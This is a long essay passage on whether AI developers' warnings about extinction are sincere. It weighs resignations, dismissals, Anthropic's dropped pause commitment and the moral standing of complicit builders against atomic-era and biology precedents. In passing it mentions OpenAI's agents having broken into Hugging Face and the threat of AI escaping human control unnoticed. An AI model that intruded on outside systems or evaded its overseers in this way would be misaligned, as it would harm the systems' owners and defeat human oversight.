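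Rotblat pieced together his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before and long after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Scientists who stayed for this reason thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others put off the debate until peace came because they accepted the argument that the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

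Most of the atomic scientists who campaigned did so after their war work had ended. By the autumn of 1945 they were returning to universities that were eager to hire them, and few risked a job by talking about the bomb. The people who signed Szilard's petition in July 1945 risked more, because they protested while still working for the Army. Groves had already tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien in 1942. Some campaigners suffered for it later, during the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s, when Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

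Most of the atomic scientists who campaigned gave up little by speaking, so their campaign is weaker evidence of sincerity than Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project. That weakness mattered less than it would for AI researchers, because anyone with a physics degree could check the scientists' claim that other countries would soon have the bomb.

### Hinton's retirement and Kokotajlo's refusal

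Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up little that he needed when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Ten years earlier, he and two students had sold their company to Google for $44 million. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. His resignation removed a conflict of interest, but he did not intend it as a protest.

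Hinton's warning did hurt his pride, because he had spent half a century on neural networks and was now telling the public that they might lead to disaster. Fortune (2023) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who also began warning people that spring, told the BBC that he felt "lost" and was no longer sure of his direction or identity. A scientist who wanted only admiration had no need to say any of this. But anyone who says that their life's work could end the world is also saying that it is extremely important, which must make the admission hurt less.

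Daniel Kokotajlo's case comes closer to Spence's model, because he risked losing money to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company and another to keep the first promise secret. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that *The New York Times* valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

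Sam Altman wrote in response to Piper's article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have been in the papers and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that company documents he had signed allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

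Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, but this doesn't weaken the signal, which depends on the loss he was prepared to accept when he refused. If he thought he had an even chance of losing $1.7 million, he accepted an expected loss of $850,000 when he could have signed and lost only the freedom to speak.

His refusal also changed what listeners could learn from other people's silence. Before May 2024, they might have been reassured that so few former OpenAI employees criticised the company. Once the exit papers were public, listeners knew that a former employee might be silent only because they had signed.

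### Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably secured their shares by then.

Axios did not report how many shares Coxon would have received, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The timing is better evidence of his motives. Someone who wanted money as well as fame could have waited until November, collected the first shares and then posted the same message. Coxon did not wait, which suggests that he cared more about something else. This evidence is not conclusive, because he posted two days after Jakub Pachocki's essay, when the subject was already in the news, and an attention-seeker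 might have feared that interest would fade before November.

Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, where he had worked for most of the previous three years. The shares gave him a possible motive for attacking Anthropic, but he accused both companies, and the temporary ban he suggested would probably have made the shares less valuable.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

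OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a press leak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Chan, Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to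 METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a rule about confidential material while doing something useful for safety. An independent reviewer who read the messages to METR could probably settle much of the dispute. Without such a review, OpenAI's vagueness is a reason to be cautious about its account, though employers often have legal reasons to say little about dismissals.

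Losing a job in this way is weaker evidence of sincerity than it might seem. If the three believed they were doing what the company expected, as they say, they did not knowingly risk their jobs, so we can infer little from the loss about how strongly they feared AI. If they knew they might lose their jobs, they made a real sacrifice, but OpenAI's complaint that they broke its rules becomes more plausible. Their letter is better evidence of sincerity, because they chose to publish it under their own names in an industry with few employers.

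The dismissals may also affect people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If they are right, a public warning from a current employee is now a stronger sign of sincerity. But fewer employees will give one, and the silence of the rest is weaker evidence that they have no concerns.

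### Rewards for leaving

Spence's argument holds only if the warner loses more than an insincere person could expect to gain by giving the same warning, but several people who left AI companies have done well afterwards.

| Person | Cost of leaving or refusing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Place at Los Alamos, papers, a period under suspicion | A career in medical physics; half of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize |
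| Hinton, 2023 | A post at Google, near retirement | A worldwide audience; a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for much earlier work |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Risk of losing about $1.7 million, which he kept | Leadership of a non-profit that forecasts AI; a widely read scenario, *AI 2027* |
| Coxon, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares | More than 150 million views within two days; a round of interviews |
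| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Their jobs, against their will | Press coverage; too early to say more |

Some people who left OpenAI have gained far more than anyone in the table. Anthropic's founders started what *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a $1 trillion public company. Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which, The Decoder notes, focuses on safety for superintelligent systems that do not yet exist. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year, before it had a product. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired, started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. Books are another possible reward. Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal documents to the press in 2021, published a memoir two years later.

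Examples like these could lead a researcher to see resignation as an investment. Suppose they would lose $500,000 in shares by resigning, but see a one in ten chance of using the publicity to found a company in which their stake would be worth $20 million. The expected gain is $2 million, four times the loss, and an insincere person would gladly accept that trade.

A listener should therefore consider what the speaker could reasonably have expected when deciding, and ignore later luck. Rotblat could not have foreseen a Nobel Prize half a century later. Coxon may well have hoped to be heard, since he had seen earlier resignations attract attention, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reports that he began his media tour on the day he posted. But his post received many times more attention than any earlier resignation post had. Wanting an audience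 also does not make a person insincere, since anyone who believed that AI could kill everyone would want one.

Giving up money is also a weaker sign of fear when the person is wealthy. A million dollars is two-thirds of the savings of someone who has $1.5 million, but only 2 percent of the savings of someone who has $50 million. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned, but a researcher who has already sold $11 million of shares, the average in OpenAI's recent staff sale, can resign and never need another job. It is also hard to believe that such a researcher stays because they need the salary.

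### Leaving or staying

Bengio (2026) addressed his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejected the labs' argument that they had to outpace China and one another.

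Bengio said he was not judging people who stayed, and granted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he asked them to consider whether they were reasoning honestly. He admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' arguments about danger because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His admission supports the suspicion that self-interest leads researchers to understate the risk.

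Bengio stood to benefit if people took his advice, because the letter was partly a recruitment notice for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) put its staff at about 15. By the time of the letter, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio wrote that it now lacked "time, and people like you". He had also never worked for a frontier lab, so he was asking others to give up jobs of a kind he had never held. These facts don't show that his argument about safety teams is wrong, and people inside the companies are well placed to check it.

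Researchers who stay at AI companies argue that they can see the newest models and influence how their company builds them. Samuel Marks gave a similar reason for staying at Anthropic. Hinton left Google when GPT-4 was the best public model, and most of what he knows about today's systems comes from the same sources everyone else uses.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained that after years of studying AI risk for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He said that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but that he was speaking only for himself. Readers of an insider's public statement usually can't tell whether the employer saw it first, or whether the author softened it as a result.

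People who stay also argue that somebody worse would replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) reports that many safety researchers feel trapped because they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue, but expect less conscientious people to take their places if they stop. Bengio, who has talked to the companies' leaders, told Fortune (2026) that the leaders reason similarly about their companies.

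The replacement argument is stronger for safety researchers than for people who work on pretraining, as Coxon did. A safety researcher who leaves may take away rare skills without slowing the race. Pretraining work makes models more capable, so even a less conscientious replacement might do no additional harm. Bengio's letter also quotes Coxon's less flattering explanation that colleagues stay because they have accepted the race as inevitable and focused on their work.

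In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. He thought an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. Working for an evaluator lets a former insider keep some access without depending on a lab for a salary. But METR needs the companies' cooperation to see what they are doing, and Korbak's dismissal could make their employees more nervous about talking to METR.

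An employee's decision to stay is only weak evidence that their warnings are insincere. Suppose half of the employees who truly fear extinction leave, along with a tenth of those who do not. Someone who thought an employee equally likely to be in either group should lower the probability of real fear from 50 percent to about 36 percent on learning that the employee has stayed. Other evidence can easily outweigh this. Benton, whom Evan Hubinger managed at Anthropic, vouches for Hubinger's estimate of the risk and points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Choosing an obscure field with poor prospects is also evidence of sincerity, though Hubinger made that choice years before most people were paying attention.

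If many people took Bengio's advice, they would also make it harder to interpret what the remaining insiders say. If 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees feared extinction and half of those 400 left, the share of worried staff would fall from 40 percent to 25 percent. A survey would then seem to show that insiders had become less worried, even though nobody had changed their mind.

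## Complicity and moral standing

Some people, including Hubinger and Marks, warn about an AI company's products while still working there. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls "Then why are you racing to build it?" the obvious response. This can be a moral objection that people who build the technology have no right to lecture others about it. It can also be an argument that their conduct is evidence against their sincerity, because they would have stopped building it if they believed what they say.

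A listener needs to know whether a critic is accusing a developer of having no right to lecture others or of not believing the warning. A developer with no right to lecture may still be telling the truth, but if the developer doesn't believe the warning, the listener has very little reason to believe it either.

### Who may condemn whom

In steps, the moral charge is:

1. People who take part in a wrong have no standing to condemn others for it.
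2. AI developers who warn about AI are taking part in building it, which is wrong if it is as dangerous as they say.
3. They therefore have no standing to condemn others for building it.
4. Warning about AI is a way of condemning the people who build it, so listeners may dismiss the warning.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote the best-known discussion of the principle in step 1. His *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain, Zvi Shtauber, said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen did not dispute this, but asked whether the ambassador was in a position to say it. He described two replies that can silence a critic even when the criticism is correct. One is "you too", which means the critic has done something just as bad. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", which means the critic shares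 responsibility for the act they condemn, perhaps because they supplied the means or left the wrongdoer no better option.

An AI executive who condemns a competitor for racing can be accused of doing the same thing, and a researcher who condemns the models she helped to train can be accused of being involved in what she condemns.

Critics soon questioned Cohen's own standing. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?*, a reply to his paper, argues that he criticized Israel out of anger and had no standing to do so. Anyone who challenges a critic's standing can expect to have their own challenged.

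Later philosophers have tried to explain why hypocrites lose the right to blame. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argued that a hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a rule, without good reason for the difference. In their view, people have the right to blame one another because they are morally equal. A hypocrite makes an exception of himself, which amounts to rejecting that equality, and so he forfeits the right.

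In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), Patrick Todd argued that people have standing to blame a wrongdoer only if they are committed to the values the wrongdoer violated. On his account, involvement in a wrong removes a person's standing only if it shows that they lack this commitment.

On both accounts, Jacob Coxon is in a fairly good position to criticise the labs. He spent years making models more capable, but he has stopped, says he regrets that work and includes himself in his criticism. Hubinger criticised his employer for lacking a plan, and producing one is partly his own team's responsibility. An executive who accused a competitor of recklessness while telling his own staff to work faster would have much less standing, unless he could justify treating the two companies differently.

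The moral charge fails at step 4, because much of what these people say does not condemn anyone. Coxon's thread contained a factual claim (AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade), an accusation (neither company is acting responsibly) and a proposal (a temporary ban on improving what models can do). If he had no standing, he would not be entitled to make the accusation, but the factual claim would be just as likely to be true and the proposal just as good or bad. A driver should still heed a warning about a faulty brake from the engineer who approved it, and someone who has broken a sensible rule can still be right that everybody needs it.

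### The duty to warn

Builders' involvement can also support the opposite conclusion, that they have a special duty to speak. American law generally does not require bystanders to rescue strangers, but it does require people who have put someone in danger to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Manufacturers must likewise warn customers about hidden dangers in their products.

AI developers have reason to speak about the danger they describe, both because they help create it and because they learn about it before the public does. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says Anthropic's founding principle requires, among other things, "speaking honestly about risks and benefits." Szilard appealed to a similar duty when he asked colleagues to sign his petition.

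If people shout down every warner who shares responsibility for the danger, they will hear mostly from those who know less about it. But warning is not a developer's whole duty. Developers who can reduce the danger by slowing down should do so, and those who cannot should still warn. The main dispute about the evidential charge is whether an AI developer can reduce the danger this way or would only let a more dangerous developer take the lead.

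### Oppenheimer and Truman

The atomic scientists faced the moral charge too, and the best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer's meeting with President Truman on 25 October 1945. Oppenheimer wanted to talk about international control of the bomb, but people remember him for saying he had blood on his hands. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the many versions of the story to their sources.

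The two best sources for the meeting date from 1946. In May, Truman wrote to Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, about a "cry baby" scientist who had come to his office and spent most of the time wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. In December, Truman told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, recorded in his journal that night that Truman claimed to have told the scientist that the blood was on Truman's own hands and "to let me worry about that".

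Both accounts come from Truman, who was disparaging Oppenheimer when he told the story months later, so they are better evidence of what annoyed Truman than of what either man said. Oppenheimer may have spoken for himself or for scientists in general. In the account of Nuel Davis, a biographer who interviewed him, Oppenheimer said "we have blood on our hands", and Truman replied, quite kindly, that it would all come out in the wash.

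Other parts of the story are probably legend. In some versions Truman offers Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands, but Truman mentioned no handkerchief in 1946. Acheson told *The New York Times* in 1969 that he had been in the room and that Truman afterwards told him never to bring "that damn fool" back. But Truman's appointment calendar shows that only Oppenheimer and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, attended. Contingent Magazine suggests that Truman said something similar to Acheson months later, and that Acheson merged the two conversations as he retold the story.

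Truman's 1946 memo also shows what can happen to a warning when the listener dislikes the person giving it. He attached it to a letter from Oppenheimer objecting to the coming bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. Oppenheimer argued that everyone knew an atomic bomb would sink a ship it hit, and that laboratory experiments would reveal more about how radiation affects naval equipment for much less money. He also doubted the wisdom of a military test while the government was trying to negotiate the abolition of such weapons. None of these objections depended on his guilt. Truman's memo called Oppenheimer a cry baby, and the tests went ahead that July.

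Truman was angry, in Contingent Magazine's interpretation, because Oppenheimer was taking credit for the bomb by taking the guilt for it, and Truman wanted that credit for himself. In their argument about complicity, Truman believed that responsibility lay with the person who decided to use the bomb, while Oppenheimer believed that it also lay with those who had made it.

### "Known sin"

In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, Oppenheimer said that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for proposing, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons, and that in some crude sense they had "known sin". Some colleagues resented this. Ernest Lawrence reportedly replied that physics had never caused him to know sin.

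Stanislaw Ulam writes in his memoirs that his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to design the Nagasaki bomb, said that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

Von Neumann's remark has some merit. "My work may destroy the world" is a boast as well as a confession, and the remark applies equally well to an AI researcher who tells an interviewer that he may have helped to end humanity. But it doesn't show that the speaker is lying, because someone who really felt guilty would say the same thing. Von Neumann also had a motive for saying this, since he was helping with the hydrogen bomb and had good reason to dislike hearing that such work was sinful.

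A confession affects a builder's moral standing more than their credibility. On Todd's account, sincere remorse can show that a person is now committed to the values they once ignored, which may restore their right to criticise others. But it is almost no evidence that their forecasts are right. Whether Oppenheimer felt guilty, for example, has little bearing on whether he was right about the arms race.

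### Latecomers and the people who spoke first

Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, made a different moral complaint in "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay in The Conversationalist (2020) about former Google and Facebook executives who had turned against their old employers. In the biblical parable, a son wastes his inheritance, ends up starving in a pigsty and goes home ready to work as one of his father's servants. His father forgives him and throws a party. Farrell argued that former technology executives go straight to the party, collecting book deals, funding for think tanks and invitations to speak without first admitting whom they hurt.

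One of Farrell's examples was Ross Lajeunesse, a Google lobbyist who left the company in 2019 and said it had changed. She thought it had merely begun to treat some insiders as it had always treated outsiders. She listed people who had never needed to change their minds, including Nighat Dad, who defends online freedom in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who runs Privacy International. Farrell feared a moral hazard, in which people have little reason to do the right thing from the start if they can take the money first and become respected critics later.

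Farrell was glad that these men had spoken out and did not say that their claims were false, but she objected to the attention and authority they received. In a follow-up, *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), she wrote that their story lacked remorse and giving up power and status "to those who did the right thing all along". She also worried that people who had created the problem would limit the discussion to timid solutions.

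Her complaint also applies to AI. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her; the company said it had accepted her resignation. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, his warnings attracted far more attention, and he told CNN that the concerns of critics like her were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

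Some of Farrell's argument bears on credibility as well as fairness. A critic who identified a problem years before the insiders did has a better track record, the guide Goldman trusted most, but only on that problem. Gebru's early warnings about bias and false information are a reason to listen to her on those subjects, but they do not settle whether Hinton is right about extinction, a concern she thinks is a distraction.

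Farrell's remedy would also lead fewer insiders to leave and speak, because they would have to lose their status before anyone listened to them. People who want to hear from insiders and also reward those who never joined will have to compromise on both aims. Former executives could make that compromise easier by following Farrell's more practical advice to pass some of their invitations on to others.

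### Does building show disbelief?

The evidential charge has fewer steps:

1. A person who believed that their work had a substantial chance of killing everyone would stop doing it.
2. Many of the AI developers who issue warnings have not stopped.
3. Those developers therefore do not believe their warnings.

Cal Newport's comparison with Ford and its burning trucks is an argument of this kind. It cannot apply to people like Coxon who have left. For those still building, the argument depends on its first step.

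People do not always act on what they believe. A doctor who smokes may believe everything she tells her patients about lung cancer. AI developers have salaries, friends and fascinating problems to keep them at work, as the scientists at Los Alamos did. Continuing to build a technology while warning about it is some evidence that the builders don't believe their own warnings, but it is far from proof.

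Developers defend their work with a weaker and a stronger argument, which people often conflate. Hinton gave the weaker one to *The New York Times* in 2023, when he said that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. If that is true, his work made things neither better nor worse. The labs usually make the stronger argument that somebody worse would build the technology if they stopped, so their participation makes the world safer.

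Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, and the fact that George would have to give up a commitment central to his life.

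In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who knowingly join in a collective harm are accountable for it whether or not their own contribution changes the result. He considered the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference.

If Williams and Kutz are right, a researcher could lower the risk of extinction by joining a lab and still share the blame for a disaster. That would support the moral charge but not the evidential one. George may be wrong to take the job, but taking it isn't evidence that he secretly thinks nerve gas is harmless.

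### The German bomb and the labs' rivals

The atomic scientists had an unusually strong case for building something terrible before somebody worse did. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, Germany had excellent physicists, and its government was murdering people across Europe. This explains how Szilard could sincerely fear the bomb and still want the United States to build it.

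The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. The German army had given up hope in 1942 of getting a bomb in time for the war, and in November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. If the German threat had been the only reason for the project, the work should have stopped then, or at the latest when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Hardly anyone left apart from Joseph Rotblat. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientists never worked harder than between the surrender and the use of the bomb.

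After Germany fell, other reasons for building the bomb replaced the original one. As the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2023) points out, the military ran the project and was still fighting Japan. General Groves and the President's advisers also knew that they would have to justify $2 billion of spending to Congress, which would be hard if they did not use the bomb. The physicist Robert Wilson, who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss the bomb's consequences, said decades later that he wished he had walked away when Germany fell, but that the idea had hardly occurred to anyone at the time.

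The labs' argument about less careful rivals is stronger than the wartime argument in one way, because it takes no spying to confirm that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies are building advanced AI. But the labs partly create the threat that each of them cites. OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google, and Anthropic as an answer to OpenAI, whereas Germany did not start its uranium research because of the Manhattan Project. The labs also cannot all be more careful than the others, so a researcher at the least careful lab who believes the argument is mistaken.

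The argument about China needs further support. It assumes that Chinese developers would continue at nearly the same speed if American developers slowed down, and that they do not rely on American progress to show them what is possible. It also assumes that China would refuse a deal to slow down together. All of this may be true, but the extinction warning does not establish it.

The labs' argument also has no natural end, because there will always be some developer who might be less careful, whereas Germany could surrender. The history of 1945 suggests that builders who cite a rival to justify dangerous work should say in advance what would end that justification.

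Anthropic used to have a partial answer to the charge of complicity. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had committed to pause development if its models approached a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) released a new version without that commitment on 24 February. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

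In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It kept the concession in a later version and explained that the situation looks likely enough to prepare for.

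The reasoning is coherent, and a company that fully believed its own warnings could have written it. The same reasoning could also justify developing AI at almost any speed. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close behind, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. Under the new policy, that is also when Anthropic has the best excuse to continue.

### Believing in a 10 percent risk and still building

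A sincere person could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, near Hubinger's estimate, and go on working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone will build superintelligence within ten years whatever one company does. The chance of extinction is 4 percent if that company builds it first and 12 percent if a rival does. If the company stays in the race, it has a one in four chance of being first. The overall chance of extinction is then 10 percent if the company stays and 12 percent if it quits.

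The overall risk is then a quarter of 4 percent plus three quarters of 12 percent, or 10 percent. If the company closed, the risk would be 12 percent. Its employees could reasonably think that they were cutting the risk by two percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 160 million lives on average, so quitting would look reckless to them.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions, as the table shows.

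| What happens | Risk if the company wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company quits | (cannot win) | 12% | 12% |
| It stays, and rivals behave as before | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| It stays, and rivals hurry to keep up | 4% | 15% | 12.25% |
| It stays, and cuts corners until it is no safer than they are | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the company's presence raises the danger from its rivals by more than about 2.7 points, it does more harm than good. So a person who puts the risk at 10 percent and builds in order to reduce it must also believe several other things:

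1. Someone else will probably build superintelligence soon in any case.
2. Their own company is considerably safer than its rivals and will remain so under pressure.
3. Its progress does not make the others go much faster.
4. They could not reduce the risk more in another way, such as by campaigning for a halt.
5. They may rightly help to impose the remaining risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it.

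A person could also build AI without thinking that doing so reduces the risk at all. They might accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe because they expect AI to cure enough diseases in the other 90 percent of cases to justify it. Few developers would defend that position in public.

The first of the five beliefs is plausible, at least while no government stops the race. The second is harder to accept now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and Hubinger has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The third looks weakest. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research has made AI development almost twice as fast. The institute campaigns against such work, so it has reason to stress the finding. Still,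 a company that accelerates this much can hardly assume that its rivals will ignore it.

Doubts about these beliefs do not support the evidential charge, because a developer can sincerely hold all five and be wrong about some of them. Critics who think the beliefs are false should conclude that the developer is making a terrible mistake, which is a more serious accusation than hype.

A better test of sincerity is whether a builder would welcome an enforceable agreement that stops everybody. Someone who builds only because rivals would otherwise win should welcome it, while someone who uses the rivals as a pretext should look for objections. The July letter in favour of pacing AI development is some evidence that its signers would welcome such an agreement, but signing is easy while none is on offer. A company would give stronger evidence by naming the terms on which it would stop and letting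 outsiders check whether it had kept its word.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week.

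The signers agree about little else. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they include AI safety researchers, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears that AI will take over, signed alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. Kutz signed too, as did R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher known for his work on hypocrisy.

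A coalition like this can agree because the statement makes only the moral charge, without taking a position on whether AI will cause extinction. Someone who believes Anthropic's warnings can sign because the company is doing what it calls dangerous, and someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense can sign because the company profits from a reputation it doesn't deserve.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, came closer to questioning Anthropic's honesty. He accused its executives of wearing "two faces", warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors about self-improving AI as a competitive advantage. But his institute's list of evidence against Anthropic ends with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which makes the company look reckless only to readers who think Hubinger meant it and may be right. The institute is consistent in treating Anthropic's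 staff as credible witnesses while denying that the company has any moral authority.

Anthropic says it is making "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company argues, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. By Fritz and Miller's definition, a hypocrite has no good reason for treating himself differently, so whether Anthropic is a hypocrite depends largely on whether this argument is sound. The company has a reason to criticise its rivals' racing and excuse its own if it is much safer than they are and does not speed them up, but not otherwise.

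The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. Critics cite both the changes that Anthropic won to SB 1047 and a federal bill that the company drafted and the press obtained in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the federal bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He credited Anthropic with taking some stands that required sacrifice, but wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". His verdict is more careful than the statement's and fits the evidence better.

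Some signers' own standing is open to question. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which joined the same race. Guillaume Verdon founded the accelerationist movement. On Todd's account, Verdon cannot blame Anthropic for moving too fast, because he isn't committed to moving slowly. He can still blame it for misleading people, if it has. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges is true no matter who signs it.

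According to its introduction, the statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" even though its rivals are racing too. Hypocrisy may well deserve this treatment, but a company that builds the same technology and never mentions the danger cannot be a hypocrite about it. If critics save their harshest words for the builder that warns, other builders may learn to keep quiet.

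### Researchers who stopped

In July 1974 a committee of eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, wrote to *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Critics say AI developers would do the same with their own technology if they were serious. The biologists had been developing the technique, which joins genes from different organisms, and feared that it could create dangerous microbes. One kind of experiment would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that could copy it. Berg had already shelved his own plan to insert monkey-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

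The signers included several of the people best placed to benefit from the experiments, and they admitted that they had little evidence that the dangers they feared were real. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

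Nobody could call these scientists hypocrites, since they restricted their own work first, or say that their conduct showed they didn't believe their own warnings. Their example also counts against the claim that competitors can never stop together, because their laboratories were competing hard for discoveries and prizes.

The biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had an easier task than an AI company would. They gave up certain experiments for several months and could carry on with the rest of their research. Few laboratories had the technique, and no company yet depended on it. Most of those laboratories relied on public funders, which could refuse to pay for forbidden work. Herbert Boyer, one of the signers, co-founded the biotechnology firm Genentech two years later, and a pause would have been much harder to arrange after that. An AI lab that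 stopped today would risk a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with no assurance that anyone would follow.

The biologists' restraint is strong evidence that they were sincere, but not that they were right. Years of experiments suggested that the work was much less dangerous than they had feared, and the US government soon relaxed its rules. James Watson came to regret signing the letter.

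## How audiences judge insiders who warn

A philosopher can argue that complicity weakens a warner's moral standing but not their credibility. Ordinary listeners may not separate the two, so a true warning from a complicit insider could fail to persuade them. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1960s, mostly about crime, pollution or climate change.

### Speaking against one's own interest

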